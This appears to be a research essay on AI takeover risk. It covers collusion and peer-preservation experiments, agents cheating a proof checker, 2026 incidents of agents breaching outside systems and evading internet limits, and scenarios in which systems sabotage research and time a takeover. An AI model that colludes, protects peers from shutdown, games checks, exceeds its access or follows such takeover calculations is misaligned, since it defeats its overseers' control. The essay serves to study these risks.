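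The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents honestly solved 37 problems in about an hour. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Others learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 per cent cheated after first refusing. Sixty-two per cent never noticed. The other 24 per cent protested without being asked to, by auditing the false proofs, warning their peers, staging boycotts or filing complaints.

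A takeover plan that divided copies in this way would have no chance of staying secret. But nobody monitored the address that received the complaints during the run, so the whistleblowers changed nothing. They also had a stake in stopping the cheating, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit a proof, and cheating took problems away from honest agents. Copies would have less reason to object to a plan that benefited all of them.

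Who hears about a plan also matters. All 100 agents could access the library, but a hidden channel may reach only those already inclined to join. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which METR (2026) investigated. A month later, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had reported it. He suspects that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

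Anderson also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents slightly different goals in the same codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. So shared weights don't guarantee cooperation. But people had given these agents their conflicting tasks, and the copies might still share a deeper aim of their own, if they ever had one.

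### Would different models collude, or report each other?

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would join a conspiracy against other players in two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a contest over shared resources. They offered an agent either a secret channel for messages to one partner or a secret strategic hint for the pair, and told it plainly that this was unfair to the others. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who could also accept or refuse.

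Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. Models from different companies also worked together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its partner for 99 per cent of the hints it accepted, and nearly all of these alliances went ahead. In the bluffing game, where Zeng and Rudzicz tested only small models, agents with the secret channel roughly tripled their scores, mostly by agreeing not to challenge each other's bluffs.

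One model that consistently refused could stop many alliances. GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 almost always offered to share the hint with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude refused every time, so only 3 and 5 per cent of their offers, respectively, led to an alliance. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint about half the time. A plotter would presumably choose the neutral description. However, a wording that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance by the larger models to 16 per cent or less, so their willingness to collude was not very firm either.

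The experiment let agents join or decline, so it measured whether conspiracies form rather than whether anyone reports them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, came closer to measuring reporting. It tested eight models from several companies. In a typical task, one agent had to grade another agent's work, knowing that a poor grade would lead to the other's shutdown. In other tasks, the agent could change the shutdown settings or had to delete files that included the other agent's weights.

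All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its grade, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights to another server. They did so more often if the two had worked well together, at rates of up to 99 per cent. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026). An AI that covers up another agent's poor work would be unreliable at monitoring other AI systems or informing on them. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family because copies of one model are likely to fail together. These results suggest that using a different family may not be enough.

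In another article, Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' two possible explanations, a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Only solidarity would suggest that AI systems might side with each other against people. A later replication with five of the models confirmed that they protect their peers, although the rates for some differed considerably from those in the original study. In a further test with four models, the AI colleague was replaced with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as often as the AI, which fits a general reluctance to harm better than solidarity. A model with that reluctance might hesitate to report another AI, but it might also hesitate to join a plot against the people it works with.

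## Would misaligned systems reveal themselves before they could win?

If AI systems seldom report each other, people will mostly have to learn of the danger from the systems' own failures. A gradual takeoff gives weaker systems many chances to fail visibly. But according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree about whether people are likely to detect misaligned AI before it is in control.

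People also disagree about what counts as a warning shot. Some alignment researchers include an AI that exploited a badly chosen reward in a boat-racing game, because it taught the field something. By that standard, warning shots have been happening for years. Others would count only an incident that killed somebody or cost millions, because a warning shot is supposed to persuade people who have ignored weaker evidence. This stricter standard matters more for resistance, since hardly anyone will organise against AI because of a failure in a computer game.

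### Why early systems might fail in public

To avoid exposure, a misaligned system has to recognise what people would object to, predict whether they will find out, and hold back if so. An early system may be useful enough to sell long before it can do all this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail, hack and expose a user. The threats gained it nothing and made it look dangerous. According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow worse behaviour.

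*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI escape control. It rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Situational awareness, which includes an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was the only property rated "weakly implausible". A system that can deceive but can't tell when deception is safe would probably get caught fairly often.

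Those ratings cover systems available up to mid-2025. The rating for situational awareness would change to "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. The review therefore supports the idea that early systems reveal themselves, but it can't establish that the systems of late 2026 still would.

Researchers who have debated the question distinguish five ways in which people might get a warning:

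- A clumsy system does something harmful, and people realise that a more capable one built the same way would deceive them.
- A misaligned system tries a deceptive plan and gets caught.
- A system that is about to be replaced tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
- Researchers demonstrate that a system is misaligned before it does any harm.
- Another AI exposes it.

If all the systems have similar goals, the last kind of warning becomes much less likely. The second and third may also become rarer, because the systems could wait and act together, and a system has less reason to fear replacement by one with similar goals. The first and fourth would hardly change, but a clumsy accident doesn't prove that an AI is hiding anything, and a laboratory demonstration may not impress anyone outside the field.

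### A world that repairs every visible fault

Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" has plenty of early warnings, and people respond to them sensibly. AI systems manage investments, run factories and design weapons. One AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators eventually shut down. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine.

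Developers have a fix for each fault. They penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light, even much later. They correct the false accounts and train the auditors on the corrected figures. They check on the city by satellite instead of trusting its own reports. People also add more cameras and audit the auditors, and these measures make them safer for several years.

But the training rewards systems for preventing anything that will later look bad to people. At first, behaving well is the easiest way to do this. As the systems come to understand the factories and sensors far better than people do, controlling what people see becomes easier. Eventually they sabotage the sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the official records continue to show a perfect world.

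People in the story have AI watchdogs, but some always report a danger they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, and others always report that nothing is wrong. People therefore have trouble telling a true alarm from a false one. A reader asked why an inspection system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that the plan must not look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out all its pitfalls. If a system could explain the danger, people would already have trained it to do so.

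He considers this one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. In a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks AI systems would more likely solve alignment, or help people reach a safer arrangement, before events became so hard to understand. He also expects society to be less competent than in the story. AI systems might then openly steal from people and commit fraud much earlier, so people would have more warnings and fewer working institutions to deal with them.

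### What repairs leave behind

Repairing misbehaving systems can make the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose a company has 100 systems, of which 60 behave well, 30 misbehave in ways its tests catch, and 10 misbehave only where nobody checks. It retrains the 30. Twenty of them learn to behave well, and the other ten learn to misbehave only where nobody checks. The company now has no visible failures, but its hidden failures have doubled to 20. If it had scrapped the 30 systems instead, it would still have had only 10 hidden failures, but it would have lost the 20 systems that retraining fixed.

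Whether the repairs were worthwhile depends on the ratio of 20 to 10, which the company can't observe. Its test results would look the same if all 30 systems had learned to behave well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make companies, governments and the wider public complacent.

Repairs that sometimes work may be more dangerous than repairs that never do. If every repair worked at every level of capability, people could make AI safe by fixing problems as they appeared. If no repair worked, accidents would keep happening, and people might well stop deploying the systems. But if repairs work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, people gain confidence and hand over more decisions while the repairs still work.

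How many failures people see also depends on the systems' goals. A system trained only to maximise output has no reason to hide that it polluted a river, because nobody has penalised it for pollution. A system trained to satisfy inspectors has a reason either to keep the river clean or to tamper with the samples. Better training goals therefore prevent some accidents but lead systems to hide others. People would probably see the most warnings from the systems with the crudest goals, as long as companies deployed them before the systems could foresee being shut down.

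### Systems that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* considers systems that care about something other than looking good. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence for its own purposes has good reason to perform well because that is how it gains influence. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy therefore rewards the appearance of trustworthiness. People can remove deceptive systems only while they, or their monitoring systems, can outthink those systems.

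At first these systems earn money for their owners and give reasonable advice, but occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and defend itself when people try to shut it down. Most people understand the general problem, but they may wait for a clear warning before acting, because nobody can tell how far the problem extends and a remedy would be expensive.

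Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." The small failures seem manageable, and the next failure may be too large to survive.

He expects the final failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few automated systems to malfunction, and their failures disrupt others. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because their position after the collapse now matters more to them than keeping their owners' trust. People would see a lot of destruction, but at first it might look like an ordinary breakdown. In a quieter version, military leaders discover that they have lost control only when their automated forces ignore an order.

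The two stories differ in how much the systems have to hide. In the first, they want the records to look perfect, so they can't move until they can control every important sensor. In the second, they only have to stop people from taking back what the systems control, so they could succeed with less capability and might strike earlier. They might also fail earlier, which would give people the medium-sized warning that Christiano fears they won't get.

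### Why every system might wait

All of this assumes that some systems act before they are strong enough to win. They might wait if AI becomes good at long-term planning before anyone aligns it. The factory and its auditor would then both foresee that somebody would eventually correct the accounts, and neither would falsify them. This would be Bostrom's treacherous turn with many systems instead of one.

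Similar systems could also wait for the same moment to defect, in which case people may have no failed attempt to learn from. The main objection is that skill at deception should grow gradually, like other skills. Unless the whole group made a sudden jump in this skill, it too would pass through a period when it had a plot to hide but was still bad at hiding it.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines how a weak system might get through this period unnoticed. In March 2028, an AI company has a misaligned system called CoCo-Q that can do all its software engineering. CoCo-Q would like to take over, but knows it is too weak. It mostly does as it is told, while subtly sabotaging research that might expose it. It finds several security flaws in its data centre but does not exploit them, because none offers a promising enough route to power. The company detects none of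 this, and in December it deploys a more capable misaligned successor, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

CoCo-Q's restraint is believable, but the story still depends on luck, because the system has to sabotage research many times without once giving itself away. It also takes those risks for a future that may not include it. Redwood Research presents the story to explain why people should offer such a system a deal, and doesn't claim that most weak systems would behave this way.

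Some systems might give no warning because they have nothing to hide yet. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses AI that has imperfect goals but doesn't plan a takeover or try to manipulate its tests during training. Such an AI might pursue a takeover later, perhaps in circumstances far outside its training, but its good behaviour until then would be sincere. The paper considers this less worrying than deliberate deception, because tests should work reasonably well on a system that isn't trying to defeat them.

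### When acting early is worth the risk

If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0, an attempt with probability p of success is worth p on average. The AI should act now only if p is greater than the value of waiting.

Suppose a system expects its company to replace it soon and values waiting at 0.05. It should act if its chance of success is above 5 per cent. A system that expects to stay in use and grow stronger might value waiting at 0.6, and would need a chance of success above 60 per cent to act.

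If many systems of the first kind acted as soon as their chance of winning rose just above 5 per cent, about 19 in 20 would fail, and people would have many failed takeovers to study. Even among those that waited for just over 60 per cent, almost two in five would fail. There would be no failures to study only if systems waited until they were nearly certain to win, or had very few reasons to attempt a takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) weighs an AI's risk of shutdown against what it would lose by confronting people, but assumes that a confrontation always succeeds. Such a model can help predict when an AI would act, but it excludes the failed attempts that would warn people.

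The value of waiting depends heavily on whether the next system will share the current one's goals. Suppose CoCo-Q is certain to be replaced, and its successor will have a 60 per cent chance of taking over. If the successor is certain to share CoCo-Q's goals, waiting is worth 0.6. If the chance of shared goals is only one in twelve, waiting is worth 0.05. Redwood Research thinks two misaligned systems would be unlikely to share goals if training picked those goals more or less at random. Developers could make shared goals even less likely by changing the training data between generations.

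CoCo-Q might hope for a reward from its successor, or try to shape the successor's goals in secret. Redwood Research doubts that either would work well. CoCo-Q can't agree on terms with its successor in advance, and the company's failure to align CoCo-Q shows that shaping an AI's goals is difficult even for people working openly.

Pressure to act early doesn't guarantee a visible attempt. Redwood Research defines an early system as one with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. If such a system values that control at 1, an attempt at 0.01 and waiting at 0.05, it will wait, even though it expects to be replaced. It might also reveal its misalignment in return for a deal it values at 0.1, such as the amnesty Alexander describes.

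Setting the value of failure at 0 assumes that people shut the system down and learn enough to stop its successors. Suppose instead that people responded weakly, so that a failed attempt was still worth 0.03 to the system. If it valued waiting at 0.05, it would then act at any chance of success above about 2 per cent. Weak responses could therefore lead to more attempts, and more warnings, from systems with little chance of winning.

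Rivals can also give an AI a reason to act early. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of defeating people today and would then have to fight any other AIs for control, with each equally likely to win. If its chance against people doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half, its overall chance of winning rises from 1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent after three years, so it should wait. If its chance against people grows by half every year while the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls to about 0.4 per cent, so it should act at once. The AI that improves more slowly therefore has more reason to attack early, which could give people a series of attempts to learn from that had little chance of success.

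That pressure disappears if the systems agree to share power, or if each expects to get what it wants whichever of them wins. The calculation also assumes that they judge their chances correctly. A system that believes it has a 70 per cent chance of success when it has 10 per cent would act too soon, and early systems seem particularly likely to make such mistakes. This is probably the best reason to expect at least one failed attempt in a gradual takeoff, because a single overconfident system is enough to cause one.

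### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems several times. In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board.

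Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed American government websites during the summer.

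People learned of these events at very different speeds:

| Incident | When it happened | When somebody discovered it | When the public learned of it | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July for the attack; 26 August for METR's findings | 5 days for the attack, 46 for METR's findings |
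| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Probing of government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | Probably weeks or months |
| Agent consulting an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it and was willing to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider could have raised the alarm. The earliest Anthropic breach also affected an outside organisation, but the public did not learn of it for at least three months.

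Delays like these use up warning time. If officials hear of an incident 90 days after it happens and need 60 days to respond, they finish on day 150. Hearing of it within a week would save more time than responding twice as fast. The recorded delays may also understate the true ones, since the table can't include incidents that nobody has discovered.

Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So greater capability hasn't yet made this kind of misbehaviour harder to see, at least in tests. But a model that recognised the simulation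 might have behaved better than it would outside a test.

None of these cases is evidence of an attempted takeover. Such evidence would require signs that a system was seeking lasting control for its own purposes, for instance by securing copies of itself that people couldn't shut down. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attackers seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic's models were also taking hacking tests when they breached real organisations. Probing a website or consulting a chatbot breaks a restriction but doesn't give an agent power over anyone.

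The incidents fit the first kind of warning best, in which a system pursues a limited aim clumsily and shows what a more capable one might do. It is harder to say how close they are to something worse. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that earlier studies don't establish which combinations of behaviours would mean a system was approaching loss of control and which would be isolated failures in a particular test. It proposes 13 indicators, grouped under three factors drawn from the study of harmful human conduct. These might help investigators compare incidents, provided the systems haven't learned which behaviour investigators look for.

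## Would people resist during a gradual takeoff?

A slower takeoff seems to allow more resistance, because people have longer to notice the danger, argue about it and organise, but even a clear warning helps only if they act on it. If officials need 60 days to shut a system down, a takeoff of several years gives them many times that long, provided they start. If something keeps people from responding year after year, a slow takeoff just gives AI systems longer to become indispensable.

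### Competitive pressure in place of speed

Two researchers compared seven takeover scenarios and concluded that the gradual ones rely on assumptions about society instead of an assumption of very rapid progress. In these scenarios, strong competitive pressure keeps people deploying AI, and those who could stop it respond badly.

The systems in these scenarios can't be so obviously dangerous that nobody would deploy them, yet they must still be misaligned years later.

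The researchers consider a scenario less plausible if it depends on many decisions all going wrong than if it would happen whichever way most of them went. Suppose people get ten opportunities to stop a gradual takeover and have a 30 per cent chance of taking each one. If the outcomes are independent, people miss all ten only about 3 per cent of the time.

But the same pressure may affect every decision. Suppose it is equally likely to be overwhelming, giving people a 2 per cent chance of acting each time, or weak, giving them a 58 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but people now miss all ten opportunities about 41 per cent of the time. Competitive pressure can therefore prevent resistance in a gradual scenario much as speed does in a fast one, because a single cause can account for every missed opportunity.

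Several things could weaken resistance during a gradual takeoff. AI earns money quickly, so developers have a reason to skimp on safety checks, particularly on how systems behave over long periods. Armies may want even early systems. If a system makes money by dubious means, its owners can spend some of that money on weakening regulation. Investors may make developers rich before they deploy anything, and so before anyone has seen harm. The evidence of harm may also be ambiguous, because life may be improving by most measures.

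If hardly anything alarming happens, ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to keep deployment going.

### Nothing happens that would rally people

In the first scenario of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI can learn by trial and error to achieve goals that people can easily measure. It can learn this way how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help build the kind of society Bob wants. As AI improves, it gets much better at the measurable goals. AI in law enforcement reduces the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors try to use their profits to influence the world, and AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

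In this scenario, Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would generally be badly directed. Some countries might slow AI down, but they would then fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith about whether things were going badly. They would be getting richer, and the AI systems' goals might not seem much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, so a movement would have trouble agreeing on what to stop.

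Ordinary politics might also become less effective. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people might keep the right to strike, but strikes by workers nobody needed would achieve little. The paper compares this with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxpayers and have less reason to listen to them.

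Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think automated forces would weaken this check, and that AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they put much pressure on it. People might therefore find it easiest to resist while their work is still needed, when they have the least reason to.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider why people wouldn't notice all this and coordinate to stop it. They argue that the pressures in different parts of society reinforce one another. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make them richer still. None of this requires AI systems to conspire or improve suddenly, so there may be no plot to expose.

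People might also knowingly accept losing control. In an online debate, one researcher predicted that most people would tolerate a slow loss of control because AI would benefit them so much. They would first try to build perfectly aligned systems, then run out of patience and settle for slightly power-seeking ones. They would pass some laws to slow AI down but wouldn't stop it forever. AI systems would eventually gain legal rights and influence culture in ways people disliked, much as young people now influence it in ways their elders dislike. He also doubted that people should try to keep control permanently.

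Small yearly losses of influence add up. If people lost 5 per cent of their remaining influence every year, they would have less than half of their original influence after 14 years and about 8 per cent after 50. No year's loss would be larger than the one before, so a person who accepted the first might find no obvious reason to refuse the next.

How bad this would be depends on what the AI systems do with their influence. Another participant in the discussion thought they might leave people alone, as the United States has no need to kill the inhabitants of a remote island. A reply drew on Critch's stories to point out that machines can survive in conditions that people can't. The machines might use up the resources people need without wishing to harm anyone, and people who had agreed to become less important would not have agreed to that.

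### The danger is visible and companies carry on

In Critch's Production Web story, people eventually understand very well what is happening. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells three versions of it. The first begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, property, construction and electricity until they need nothing from anyone else. They replace their human workers and give them generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the paper trail they need for audits.

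Board members start to wonder whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. But a legal case is hard to bring, because competition law focuses on consumer welfare and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone is certain of the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.

In another version, the banks automate and keep up. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs too or become less important. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments decide not to because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

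In this version, people begin to resist. They recognise the problem, make a clear demand and take it to a government with an army. The AI systems don't have to defeat or deceive that army, because the government isn't willing to fight its own citizens.

Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Closing one automated company would likewise change little, because a competitor would take over its business. A boycott or ban aimed at one company would therefore be weak resistance. Critch suggests it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to hold back one member. Here, that would mean easing the competitive pressure on all the companies.

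One critic objected that a company with well-aligned AI could also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently. Competition alone doesn't explain why such a company would act against its shareholders' interests. If this is right, the scenario also requires widespread alignment failure, and people would have powerful allies wherever alignment had succeeded. But a company can serve its shareholders and still harm everyone else, so aligned companies might not all side with the public.

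A reader of Critch's stories noted that the slow version requires people to fail to coordinate for years, while a faster version with a sudden betrayal requires much less failure. A slow enough takeoff would remove most of the danger with a single AI, but the reader thought it would remove less of the danger with many AI systems under competitive pressure.

### When a growing movement is already too late

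People in the Production Web ask for a shutdown after they have lost the power to get one. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* defines the point of no return as the day people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day can come before humanity as a whole loses the ability. If a government could still stop AI but nobody could persuade it to, Kokotajlo's point of no return would already have passed.

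In his example of weak AI systems spreading through the economy, people wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want to slow AI down in the first year, and their share grows by 10 points a year as failures accumulate. The AI industry is still small, so 15 per cent support is enough to pass a law. But as more jobs, pensions and tax revenue come to depend on AI, the support needed rises by 15 points a year.

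| Year | Voters who want a slowdown | Share needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

The movement can win in the first year and can still narrowly win in the second. By the fifth, it has three times as many supporters but is further from winning than ever. Newspapers would report growing resistance, although the last good opportunity had passed three years earlier.

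A commenter in another discussion of gradual takeoff thought something like this was already happening. The commenter said that much less of the stock market's value had depended on AI investment five years earlier, and that people were now using that dependence as an argument against a ban. The argument would probably be stronger in another five years.

The point of no return is final only if nothing can reverse the trend. In the example, if a disaster in the fourth year raised the movement's support from 50 to 70 per cent, the movement would win.

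### Nuclear restraint and climate delay

People have responded very differently to large technological dangers they recognised, and the researchers who compared the takeover scenarios contrast nuclear weapons with climate change. If the response to AI resembles the response to nuclear weapons, we would expect unprecedented support for preventing an unprecedented harm. It would be strange for governments to keep deploying AI through a series of worsening disasters, just as it would have been strange for the United States and the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage.

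The climate comparison is less encouraging. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Decades later, the problem is still getting worse. Fossil fuels were too useful for people to give them up at the first plausible evidence of harm, and AI might be even more useful.

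The researchers suggest that the nuclear comparison would hold if a smaller version of the disaster had already happened, harm followed quickly from a bad decision, and people were sure before deployment that it would be catastrophic. The climate comparison fits better if profits come long before the damage and most of the damage falls on others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
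| Delay before harm | Minutes | Decades | Days for a break-in, years for a gradual loss of influence |
| Who is harmed | Everyone, including the attacker | Mostly people other than the emitter | Outsiders at first, perhaps everyone later |
| Clear precedent | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No single first disaster | Break-ins, but no attempted takeover |
| Certainty beforehand | High | Low for a long time | Experts disagree |
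| Cost of holding back | Fairly low, since unused weapons still deter | High | High, since AI earns money only when people use it |

The last row may be the most important. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons after 1945 but still built tens of thousands of them. Missiles are useful to their owners even when they stay in their silos, but an AI has to run to be useful, so the equivalent of nuclear restraint would require companies and countries to give up most of what they built the AI for.

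The nuclear and climate comparisons also suit different kinds of failure. If an AI system attacks a power grid, people can see the damage at once and probably trace it to a developer, which makes nuclear-style restraint more likely. If people slowly lose influence over their economy, they face the same difficulty as with climate change, and may not even have an agreed measurement, like global temperature, of how much they have lost.

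### Would society really stay passive?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual takeover scenarios underestimate human resistance because they describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out opposition that might hold it back. He criticises one model for explicitly assuming that nothing except limited resources disrupts AI as it improves itself until it far exceeds people. He also says that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider open conflict, because they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution.

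Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has often led to organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

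These examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Most of them were also defending their livelihoods. A strike over pay or jobs isn't resistance in the sense used here unless the strikers also want to keep AI from gaining control, though it might have that effect anyway. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people keep political power by remaining necessary, a union contract that preserves human jobs could do more to prevent a takeover than a demonstration outside an AI company.

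Jedlička also expects people to organise on both sides. Workers, investors and companies that depend on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" and defend AI against those who had lost their jobs or independence. This is close to the civil war that governments fear in the Production Web. People's beliefs about AI would matter as much as what it had actually done. If a company cut jobs because of bad management and the public blamed AI, the layoffs could strengthen a movement against AI.

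Such a movement might form before AI becomes very dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. Early alarm would help with Kokotajlo's problem, since people would organise while there was less opposition. But the alarm could fade if the predicted disasters took too long to appear.

### What people did in 2026

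The companies themselves responded fastest to the AI break-ins of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills.

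OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, no more than 11 days after the incident. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so outsiders who wanted to object may have learned of it three weeks late.

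The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

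Some people in the industry wanted a more general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match this. Employees also wrote a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

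The American government set up voluntary oversight of AI companies while also investigating some of them. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page based on corporate "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, set up internal teams to check their controls, and submit to outside audits. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding. The next day, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

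On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The force first met in mid-October, and RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including how people can keep control of AI models. It has 120 days, until about February 2027, to make recommendations.

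According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would be stronger than anything in the accord and could shorten the delay before officials learn of an incident. Two Democratic members of Congress criticised the initiative. Lori Trahan said it had no lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or only good publicity.

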